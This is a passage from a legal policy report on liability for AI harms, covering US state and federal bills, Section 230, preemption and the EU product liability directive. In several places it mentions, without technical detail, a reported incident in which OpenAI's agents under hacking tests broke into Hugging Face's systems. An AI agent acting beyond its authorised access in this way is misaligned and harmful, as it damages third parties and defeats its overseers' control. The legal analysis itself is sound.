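He seems to have been right. The Senate extended the bill's committee deadline several times, then sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May without a recorded vote (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). Another bill from the same session, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act*, took the opposite approach. It would have set product liability rules for AI systems and made some companies that modify a system liable as if they had developed it.

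### California's SB 813: a shield that did not survive

Jerry McNerney's bill went through more changes than either of the other bills. Fathom sponsored it and, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), expected to be one of the few organisations able to qualify as certifiers.

| Version | Effect of certification or an audit in a lawsuit |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | A complete defence to claims for injury and property damage, except for intentional misconduct |
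| April 2025 | A presumption that the developer took due care, which evidence could overcome |
| January 2026 | None listed |
| Signed in September 2026 | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

The first version was more generous to companies than SB 3444 in some respects. It covered accidents of any size and protected companies that used a certified model as well as the model's developer. The committee gave the example of a company that buys certified software for a fleet of self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could recover nothing from either company, because neither had meant to hurt anyone.

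McNerney accepted the presumption in April 2025. This gave up most of the protection, because a negligence plaintiff has to prove carelessness anyway, and any contrary evidence the court accepted would have overcome the presumption. By January 2026 the presumption had also been removed from the bill's provisions, although the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) still included its cost to the courts in a leftover fiscal estimate.

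The law includes neither the immunity nor the presumption from earlier versions. The final text, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with recognised expertise in AI risk. Developers don't have to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under one of the standards identified under the law is relevant evidence, and the court decides how much weight it deserves.

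That is close to what the bill's opponents had wanted. The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people, had told the Senate committee in 2025 that courts could already consider, without an immunity law, whether a company had followed a good standard.

The clause can also work against a developer. If an auditor warned that nobody had tested the agent for break-ins, the train victims would want the jury to see the audit. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reads the clause as a possible mitigating factor for companies but says its exact meaning is unclear. In *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), the Business Software Alliance feared that companies would feel obliged to buy audits in case they were sued. It asked for a provision preventing plaintiffs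 from using the lack of an audit, by itself, to prove negligence. The final text has no such provision, although it states that failing to meet a standard doesn't create liability on its own.

A jury would also have reason to ask who chose the auditor. The law lets developers pay their own auditors at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The experiment with factory auditors in Gujarat suggests this rule may not be enough.

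When the bill passed, the software alliance still opposed it, but OpenAI, a member of the alliance, supported it, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). By then, the bill did not shield OpenAI from liability.

### Who recovers after the train accident

The table shows how each text would apply to the collision if the developer had met the Illinois bill's conditions. It covers only what the families could collect from the developer. The California column shows ordinary negligence law, because SB 813 leaves it in place.

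| The developer was | Rhode Island H 5224 | Illinois SB 3444 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | $1.2 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| Careless | $1.2 billion | Nothing | $1.2 billion |
| Reckless | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion, and possibly punitive damages |

The Rhode Island figures hold only if the freight company had no reason to expect the break-in. In California the families would also have to prove what the careless developer did wrong, and a clean audit would make that harder. They could bring a product liability claim as well.

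Under the Illinois bill, a careless developer's liability would depend on what its protocol required. A company that skipped a test for break-ins before release would lose the shield and owe $1.2 billion if its protocol required the test, but would owe nothing if the protocol never mentioned it. A company's lawyers would therefore want the protocol to require as little as the bill allowed.

### Why the transparency laws create no new claims

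Three large states did pass laws on frontier AI, and all three leave injured people to sue under existing law. California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in late 2025. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), less than two months after SB 3444 stalled. The Daily Herald says the Illinois law mirrors the other two.

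California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. It also protects whistleblowers. Illinois's SB 315 adds an annual audit by an outside organisation, a requirement that California's legislature considered for SB 53 but dropped. Developers in Illinois have 72 hours to report an incident, or 24 if it poses an imminent danger. Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, and MS Law Group puts the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect in January 2027, although many of its duties start in 2028, according to the Legal Examiner.

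The explanation is partly political. Opponents of SB 1047 had attacked its liability provisions most, and Wiener told a hearing that SB 53 was "not about liability, it's about transparency", according to a transcript published by CalMatters. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

There is also a legal reason, which is that a tort claim needs an injury, and failing to publish a report usually injures nobody by itself. A state that wants the report before an accident has to be able to fine the developer even if nobody has been hurt. Every state also already had negligence law, but victims and officials lacked information about what developers knew.

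A $3 million fine is 0.25% of the $1.2 billion that the train accident would cost, so the laws may affect a developer's finances more through their effect on private lawsuits than through fines.

### How a reporting duty becomes evidence

Even if a law gives victims no right to sue under it, they can ordinarily use a violation as evidence in a negligence case. The effect varies by state. California presumes that a company was careless if it broke a relevant safety law. In Illinois, the violation is evidence of negligence, which the company can answer by showing that it acted reasonably. New York courts can treat breach of a specific duty in a state statute as negligence in itself.

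Suppose the developer's published framework promised to test agents for unauthorised access before release, but the developer skipped the test. A company's own safety policy can already count against it, but because the law requires the company to follow its framework, the families could also argue that the test was legally required. An Illinois audit report would also help them, because the auditor must describe material deviations from the law's requirements and the company's explanation for them.

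A missed report would help the families' case much less. If the developer had failed to report that the agent broke into another system a month earlier, the families would have to show that a report would have led officials to prevent the collision. A court might also decide that a filing deadline is not a safety rule.

In Illinois, state officials receive the full audit reports, while the public sees summaries. SB 315 exempts some of the information from the state's freedom of information law. The families would probably have to sue the developer and request the rest in discovery.

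These laws reduce the disincentive that worries Ramakrishnan, since a developer can't lawfully avoid writing a framework or reporting a serious incident. But the framework can still be vague, and the Illinois auditor checks mainly whether the company has complied with the law and its own controls, so a company that promises little has few commitments to breach. Competitors have to publish frameworks too, which limits this problem because the train victims could compare them in court.

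## Writing a federal rule: product liability, Section 230 and preemption

If the developer was merely careless, the families in the train accident could collect $1.2 billion under Rhode Island's 2025 bill but nothing under Illinois's. Congress could set a single national rule instead. It could give victims a new claim in federal court, take away a defence that developers might use, or limit what victims can claim. Because victims' existing rights come mostly from the states, Congress would also have to decide how far federal law should displace state law, which is known as preemption.

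Congress had enacted none of the main proposals by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Effect on liability | Last recorded step |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Creates a federal product liability claim | Sent to a Senate committee, September 2025 |
| Trump America AI Act | Creates similar claims and repeals Section 230 | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Makes companies liable for hacking by AI agents | Announced, October 2026 |
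| CLAIM Act | Makes it easier for third parties to sue developers | Draft, October 2026 |
| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act | Removes a defence | Failed in the Senate, December 2023 |
| RISE Act | Protects developers when professionals use their products | Introduced, June 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act | Overrides some state rules on AI developers | Introduced, July 2026; a sponsor is rewriting it |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Overrides some state rules on AI developers | Private draft, October 2026 |

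### Treating AI as a product

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) in September 2025. The bill would let people sue an AI developer in federal court over careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defective condition that made the product unreasonably dangerous. The developer would be strictly liable for a defective condition even if it had taken "all possible care".

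The bill would settle several questions on which courts now differ. It would treat AI systems as products, and its definition is wide enough to include most software. Victims could recover for financial loss and distress, which negligence law rarely covers without a physical injury. A model's design would include "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could hardly argue that it never designed its agent to break into computers. A jury could also infer a defect without identifying the flaw if the accident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. Ramakrishnan proposes a similar malfunction rule for negligence cases.

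Most of the bill's wording is older than modern AI. Its rule on defective design, which would usually require a plaintiff to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk, closely follows the American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement on product liability. The strict liability clause resembles the institute's 1965 version. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* also traces part of the bill to a model act from the American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for conservative state legislators.

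The bill explains how to prove a bad design but not what makes a condition "defective" under the strict liability clause. If a judge applied the alternative-design test to that clause, the families in the train accident would have to describe a safer model, and strict liability would add little to negligence. If the judge asked whether the model was more dangerous than people expected, the developer could owe $1.2 billion even if nobody knew how to build a safer one. Weil's rule would not require a defect. The bill also doesn't require insurance or charge developers for near misses, so it does little about catastrophes too large to compensate.

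Under the bill, a company that only uses an AI product would normally not be liable, but it might have to pay in place of a developer that was insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts. In the train accident, the freight company could owe whatever the bankrupt developer would have owed. It could claim the money back, but the developer would have nothing left to repay it. Large customers would therefore have a reason to ask about a developer's assets and insurance before relying on its model. Read literally, the rule also covers people who use a chatbot at home, which the bill's sponsors probably didn't intend.

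The bill would help Hugging Face less. One of its headings refers to harm to a "business or consumer", but the clause creating the right to sue lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. Courts usually read "individual" to mean a human being. The design rule also concerns the product at the time of its "sale or distribution", and at least one of the models in the break-in had not been released.

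The bill would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could give victims stronger protection. Even if Illinois had passed SB 3444, victims of a careless developer could have used the federal claim. Victims could also sue over harm that happened before the bill became law, usually within four years of discovering the harm and its cause.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* quotes support for the AI LEAD Act from the Transparency Coalition and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that the act and another Hawley bill would set back American AI and the economy. The act went to the Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, and wtfvote.us' *AI LEAD Act* lists no later action.

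Senator Marsha Blackburn put very similar rules into the Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages that she released on 18 March 2026. Developers would face negligence, strict liability and warranty claims, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). Businesses that substantially modified a product or deliberately misused it would be liable as developers. The draft would also create a duty of care for chatbots and treat violations as unfair or deceptive practices under the Federal Trade Commission Act. The government could fine advanced AI developers at least $1 million a day for not taking part in mandatory federal evaluations, even before anyone was hurt.

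### Liability for rogue agents

On 30 September 2026 a Senate subcommittee held a hearing about AI agents, prompted partly by the Hugging Face break-in. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that the subcommittee's chairman, Hawley, argued that AI developers should pay for faulty products as other manufacturers do, but that the hearing ended without agreement on next steps. Grande (2026), in *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, reports that senators from both parties wanted civil and criminal liability for users as well as makers.

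Hawley had outlined a bill in the *Washington Post* the day before. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes him as wanting companies to be liable when they design agents "in a reckless fashion". The AI Agent Accountability Act, which he announced with the Democrat Chris Murphy, seems to require less from a plaintiff. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, a developer would be liable if it failed to adopt reasonable safeguards when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. Federal and state attorneys general could also seek injunctions.

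This would fix the main difficulty with using the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against OpenAI, that it requires an intentional break-in. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, so it could hardly deny knowing about that ability. The case would depend on whether its containment was reasonable, much as in a negligence suit. The existing act also lets some victims recover the cost of responding to a break-in. If the new bill uses that remedy, Hugging Face could avoid the rule against recovering purely financial loss.

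The criminal part is harder to justify. Keith reports that participants in a Congressional Internet Caucus panel in October warned against inferring criminal intent just because an agent had broken the law. Criminal liability usually depends on the defendant's state of mind, although some statutes require only recklessness.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Third parties, such as strangers poisoned in a railway station, have the most trouble showing that a developer owed them a duty. The draft would help them more if it also made carelessness or causation easier to prove. On the same day, Senator Maria Cantwell published a framework for frontier AI. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework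 for Frontier AI* lists its six areas, which include safety standards, testing and audits, but not liability.

### Removing the Section 230 defence

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a forum user posts instructions for making a toxin and a reader follows them and poisons people, the victims can sue the user but generally not the forum, even if its owner knew about the post. The protection covers state tort claims and most federal civil claims, but not federal criminal charges.

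A service loses Section 230's protection if it was responsible, even "in part", for creating or developing the information. A developer seems at least partly responsible for the instructions its chatbot composes, because it built and runs the system. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the section, have said that it doesn't cover generative AI. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same during oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, although the Supreme Court decided the case without ruling on the section.

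Developers can reply that a model answers a user's request and learned its patterns from other people's writing. Courts have protected websites that automatically process other people's words. In 2016, for example, a federal appeals court protected Google after its search results joined fragments of text in a way that seemed to connect a man with a child abuse case. A chatbot that quotes a web page is similar to a search engine that shows excerpts from one.

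In 2008 another appeals court held that a website loses Section 230 protection if it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. A chatbot that works out why the poisoner's procedure failed and corrects it would seem to do that. Section 230 would have little bearing on the Hugging Face break-in, because a claim over hacking doesn't treat OpenAI as a publisher. Character Technologies, which had the most obvious opportunity to use the defence, relied instead on the First Amendment when it asked Judge Conway to dismiss Megan Garcia's suit.

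Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal tried to settle the matter in June 2023 with the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. The bill would have made the defence unavailable against claims involving a service's use or provision of generative AI. Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent that December, but Senator Ted Cruz objected, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

Blackburn's draft would repeal all of Section 230 two years after becoming law. PYMNTS notes that conservatives who say the section lets platforms censor them have long targeted it, so support for repeal goes well beyond concern about AI.

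Repealing Section 230 could affect websites that host other people's models more than it affects developers. Suppose a programmer removes a model's refusals and uploads the result to a website, where the station poisoner downloads it. The website could argue that Section 230 protects it because the file was information from someone else. Without that protection, it would have to defend itself under ordinary negligence law, and a court might consider how carefully it screened uploads.

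The AI LEAD Act doesn't mention Section 230, so a developer could still raise it as a defence to the new federal claim. The bill's findings describe its rules as applying "without implicating expressive speech", which suggests that its sponsors expect courts to treat these suits as disputes about design. Judge Conway took that approach, but Eric Goldman's objection to it would also apply to suits under the bill.

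### Limiting claims

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It would protect a developer from civil suits over errors its product makes when a doctor, lawyer, engineer or other licensed professional uses it to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish information about the model's testing and intended behaviour, and warn professionals about its known failures. Reckless developers would lose the protection. The text on congress.wiki expressly overrides state claims over such errors, but not claims for fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

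The idea is reasonable for a doctor who can check a scan and carries malpractice insurance, but it works less well when the professional's mistake injures many people. Suppose an engineer relies on an AI model's calculation and a dam fails, causing $500 million in harm. If the engineer's firm has $10 million in assets and insurance, the people downstream would have nobody to sue for the other $490 million, even if the model's developer had been careless. The act would not affect the station poisoning or the train accident, because neither the poisoner nor the freight company was a licensed professional serving a client.

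Congress has given other industries broader protection. A 2005 statute bars most suits against gun makers over crimes committed with their products. Dean Ball would offer certified AI developers roughly the same protection, but with audits. A 1986 statute limits suits against vaccine makers but pays injured people from a fund financed by a tax on each dose. An AI law modelled on the gun statute would probably leave the victims of the station poisoning with nothing from the developer. One modelled on the vaccine statute could pay them, though such a fund could not cover a disaster costing trillions.

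### How a clause decides whether state suits survive

A federal law can override state law expressly or by conflicting with it, and much depends on the exact wording. The hypothetical clauses below might appear in an act requiring frontier developers to publish safety plans and hire auditors.

| Type | Sample wording | Station poisoning suit, if the developer obeyed the act |
|---|---|---|
| Express override | "No State may enforce any requirement for the safety of a frontier model that differs from this Act." | Probably fails |
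| Savings clause | "Nothing in this Act limits a claim for damages under State common law. Compliance with this Act is not a defence to such a claim." | Probably survives |

The override could block lawsuits even though it doesn't mention them. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a man sued after a catheter burst in his artery during a heart procedure. Federal law barred states from setting different requirements for medical devices, and the Supreme Court held that a jury verdict would impose such a requirement. Injured patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke the federal rules. Under the same reading, the families in the station case would have to show that the developer broke a federal rule, and a developer that had published its plan and passed its audit might not have broken any.

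Changing one noun in a preemption clause could change whether it bars tort suits. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a man sued an engine maker after a boat's propeller struck and killed his wife. Federal law barred states from enforcing a boat safety "law or regulation" that differed from federal rules. The Supreme Court decided that this phrase did not include common-law claims, so the suit could continue.

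A savings clause is safer for victims, but federal law can still preempt their suits. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a woman injured in a car without an airbag sued Honda for not installing one. The federal statute had a savings clause much like the sample, but regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that her suit conflicted with that policy. The same could happen if an AI act let developers choose between filtering requests and checking users' identities, and a jury then found a developer negligent for choosing only one.

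### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It would require audits and let the commerce secretary restrict a developer whose actions create an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

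Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Other clauses preserve generally applicable law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The station poisoning suit would very probably survive, because negligence law applies to everyone and a claim that the developer's filters were too weak concerns none of the three subjects.

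Rhode Island's strict liability bill is a closer case. It targets AI, so it isn't generally applicable, but it seems to fall outside section 9(b) because it requires no disclosure, audit or report. It might not have survived the same sponsors' June draft, which would have overridden, for three years, state regulations aimed at model development. The Hill's *House lawmakers introduce draft for national AI framework* (2026) reports that the June draft expressly left laws of general applicability and the common law alone. A state that adopted Weil's insurance requirement might also have trouble under section 9(b) if it made developers hire outside testers, because that looks like auditing.

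Plaintiffs could still lose some evidence of negligence. For example, they can now cite a developer's breach of California's SB 53, which deals with the subjects section 9(b) covers. If federal law displaced a duty like those in SB 53, plaintiffs would have to rely on a breach of the federal version instead. The word "new" leaves it unclear whether the section would affect state laws already in force.

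Trahan changed her approach on 19 November. Her summary of a revised bill calls for "floor preemption", under which stronger state laws would stand and weaker ones would be preempted. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. A floor would reduce the risk that federal law preempts tort suits, but someone would have to decide which law is stronger. A state law that imposes strict liability but requires no audits is not clearly stronger or weaker than a federal law that requires audits but imposes no liability. A liability shield like Illinois's SB 3444 might also survive, because it limits damages without changing the rules on audits and reports.

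At a panel on 1 December, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objected to a three-year preemption provision because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade association, replied that companies need one standard they can follow in all 50 states. That argument is stronger for state reporting rules than for negligence, because companies in every other industry already face 50 versions of negligence law.

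### Anthropic's draft and the Senate talks

Politico reported in October that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers its own draft bill. The bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The FRONTIER Act covers essentially the same three subjects. In June Anthropic had said that states should keep full authority to legislate unless Congress passed a strong law.

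Under the draft, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model only if a disaster was foreseeable and imminent and would kill or badly hurt more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in losses. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. An accident that killed 40 people and injured few others would fall below that threshold, so victims and the public would depend more on tort law.

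Whether tort law would be available depends on the savings clause, if the draft has one. Without one, a developer sued for concealing a dangerous test result could argue, as Medtronic did, that a verdict against it would amount to a state rule on disclosure. The developer would have a weaker argument against a suit over poor filters.

Senators John Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a different bill in September that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). It would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. That could override much more state law than a clause limited to audits and reports, because almost any suit over a catastrophe concerns an AI risk. Victims would then need a savings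 clause, or a court willing to read "laws" as the Supreme Court did in *Sprietsma*.

President Trump has also tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 told the attorney general to create a task force that would challenge these laws in court, and the Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy statement that would treat some of them as preempted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has that power. In general, only Congress, or an agency using authority from Congress, can displace state law. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

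### The scholars' part in the federal bills

Weil testified for a liability bill in Rhode Island, but public accounts of the federal bills don't mention him or Ramakrishnan as a witness, adviser or source. The expert quoted in reports of the September hearing was Chris Painter of METR, who asked for more disclosure about models and incidents. The clearest scholarly influence on the AI LEAD Act is the American Law Institute's Restatements, which long predate the current debate.

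The connection to the bills on regulation is closer. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, where Weil is a fellow, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He was commenting on a finished draft, so this doesn't show that LawAI advised either sponsor. Ball worked at the White House in 2025 and helped write its AI Action Plan, which is a general policy document, not a liability bill.

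### Prospects in the new Congress

Bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Durbin and Lummis are leaving the Senate, so the AI LEAD and RISE acts will need new lead sponsors. Democrats will hold the Senate by 56 seats to 44 and the House by at least 259 to 173, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans. Hawley would be an obvious candidate to support a liability bill.

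Trump suggested in September that he wouldn't sign a bill setting new rules for AI, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in a full House. But his administration is friendlier to liability than to regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules, according to Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. Legal experts told Eastland that those laws may not be strong enough to deal with AI agents. A bill that only clarified who is liable would be closer to the administration's position than a licensing scheme, but Bessent and Sacks could still object that existing law is enough.

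## Europe's choice: a withdrawn fault directive and a new product rule

From 9 December 2026, European Union member states must treat software, including AI, as a product whose maker is liable for defects without proof of fault. Congress has not decided whether AI is a product. The European Commission, which drafts EU law, proposed the EU rule in September 2022 together with another to help victims who sue over carelessness, but withdrew the second proposal in 2025. Both were directives, which the 27 member states must write into their own law, or "transpose".

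| | AI Liability Directive | Revised Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the claim | Fault, as national law defines it | A defective product |
| Who can claim | Anyone, including companies | Individuals |
| Losses covered | Whatever national law covers | Death, injury, some damage to property and data |
| Defendants | Anyone at fault, including users | Makers, importers and some others in the supply chain |
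| Outcome | Withdrawn in 2025 | Applies from 9 December 2026 |

### Making fault easier to prove

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) would have kept each country's definition of fault but changed how victims proved their case. EUbusiness gives the example of a company that delivers parcels by drone and ignores the instructions for use. Suppose it flies a drone outside the approved area and the drone injures a pedestrian. The pedestrian would have to prove that the company broke a duty meant to prevent such injuries, and that the drone's behaviour injured her. If the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced that behaviour, the court would presume that it did, and she would not have to explain the software. The company could still show that something else was to blame. The presumption would not apply if the company had only failed to register the drone, because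 that is unlikely to change how the drone flies.

Under the proposal, a court could also order a company to disclose evidence about a "high-risk" system, a category in the EU's AI Act that includes recruitment software and safety controls for infrastructure. The court could order disclosure even before a lawsuit if the company had refused the victim's request for the evidence. If a defendant disobeyed the order, the court would presume that the defendant had broken the relevant duty.

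Neither tool would have helped the families in the station poisoning much. A general chatbot is not normally a high-risk system, so they could not have used the disclosure rule. The presumption would have linked the developer's carelessness to the model's output, but the families would still have had the harder task of showing that the poisoner would have failed without that output.

The Commission had considered strict liability with compulsory insurance for particularly risky uses of AI, following a request from the European Parliament in 2020. Consumer groups, academics and members of the public strongly supported that option in a consultation, while most businesses called strict liability disproportionate. The Commission chose to start with the rules on proof and reconsider strict liability five years after the deadline for writing those rules into national law. In September 2024, an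 impact study by the Parliament's research service proposed going further by covering general-purpose models and combining fault-based with strict liability.

### The withdrawal

The Commission's staff had updated its proposed AI Liability Directive to match the final AI Act (European Commission, *AI Liability Directive*, 2024). In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. According to Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026), the withdrawal was also part of the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

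The Commission had originally argued that the directive would be good for business. It cited a survey in which 43% of companies planning to adopt AI named liability as an external obstacle, and estimated that common rules would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the European AI market. After the Commission withdrew the proposal, companies had no new law to follow but still faced separate fault liability rules in each of the 27 member states.

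Axel Voss, the German centre-right member who was steering the proposal through Parliament, opposed the withdrawal. Members argued about it again on 22 October 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Stanciuc reports that the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, asked for a new act covering the testing and development of AI. "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative," she said. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that Europe already had a full set of rules in the AI Act.

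Van Sparrentak's comparison is a better argument for the surviving directive than for the withdrawn one, because the surviving directive covers both exploding chargers and AI models. Her request about testing identifies a real gap, since that directive concerns products that a company has released or put into use. Kokalari's answer is incomplete because the AI Act regulates companies but does not set up a scheme to compensate victims. In 2022 the Commission itself called safety rules and liability "two sides of the same coin", because some harm would happen despite the rules.

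### Who is liable, and for what

The *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853), adopted by the European Parliament and Council in 2024, replaces a directive from 1985. It covers software, whether installed or used online, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. The directive therefore settles for Europe whether software is a product, which American judges are still deciding in the chatbot cases. It does not count information as a product, however, so European courts may face a similar dispute over whether a claim concerns an app's design or its words.

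A victim can sue the manufacturer of the product, the manufacturer of a defective component, and anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it commercially. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, a person or company in the EU appointed to act for it. Distributors and some online platforms are liable if they can't identify a responsible company in the EU within a month. When several companies are liable for the same harm, the victim can collect the full amount from any of them.

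Only individuals can claim under the directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but excludes property used only for work and any data used for work. It also doesn't cover financial loss alone, breaches of privacy or discrimination. Hugging Face therefore could not claim under it, even if OpenAI had already released the models involved.

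Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) notes that the directive removes the old €500 threshold for property claims and the financial caps on liability. Member states may not limit a company's liability to victims under the directive, so none could pass a liability shield like Illinois's SB 3444 for these claims.

### Defects and how to prove them

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires, even if it carries a warning label. Courts must consider foreseeable uses, cybersecurity requirements and the product's ability to learn after its release. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer remains liable for harm from a product it designed with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour.

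The victim has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once the victim has shown that a claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, including documents it has to compile for the purpose. The court must presume a defect if the company does not comply, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that harm, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule for American negligence cases resembles this last ground. If the defect is proven and typically causes that kind of harm, the court presumes causation too.

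Another presumption, which could matter most for AI, applies when technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove. The victim then only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity. The rule considerably lowers the burden of proof in countries whose courts normally require a high degree of probability. The change is smaller by American standards, since US courts already accept "more likely than not". The company can rebut all these presumptions.

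### The defence for undiscoverable defects

Under the development-risk defence, a company escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge available while it controlled the product. The defence covers some of the accidents for which Weil most wants strict liability, those that current science can't predict.

The defence has three limits. It depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not on what the company knew, so a developer gains nothing by failing to run a test that others would have run. It covers only defects that could not have been discovered. Developers know that users can talk models out of their safeguards, so they could hardly call that weakness undiscoverable, even if nobody knew how to remove it. A developer that hosts its model and can update it also has to keep up with new research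 for as long as it does so.

Member states may keep existing laws that exclude this defence, and may exclude it for specific categories of product if they can justify doing so in the public interest. A country could therefore try to remove it for frontier models, after notifying the Commission and waiting up to six months. The victim would still have to show a defect. The directive also allows national liability on other grounds, and gives strict liability for genetic engineering as an example, so a country could probably adopt something close to Weil's rule for abnormally dangerous AI.

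### Free and open-source software

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a commercial product, the company, not the original author, is liable for defects in the software.

The directive's exemption for non-commercial open-source software probably protects a university that publishes a model's weights. It's less clear whether it protects a large company that gives a model away to attract customers, because the directive treats supply free of charge as commercial if it has a business character. Some open models have licences that restrict their use, and these may not qualify because the preamble describes open-source software as free for anyone to use, modify and redistribute.

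### Transposition

Many member states were late in writing the directive into national law. In the summer of 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage, and five with no known public progress (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain). Germany published its act on 27 October. In November, a Swedish parliamentary committee backed a bill that would take effect on 1 January 2027, more than three weeks after the deadline, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026).

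The delays matter because a victim generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until the country has transposed it. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the victim may be able to claim compensation from the state.

The directive generally forbids countries to be stricter or more lenient than its text, but some differences remain.

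| Country | Main difference |
|---|---|
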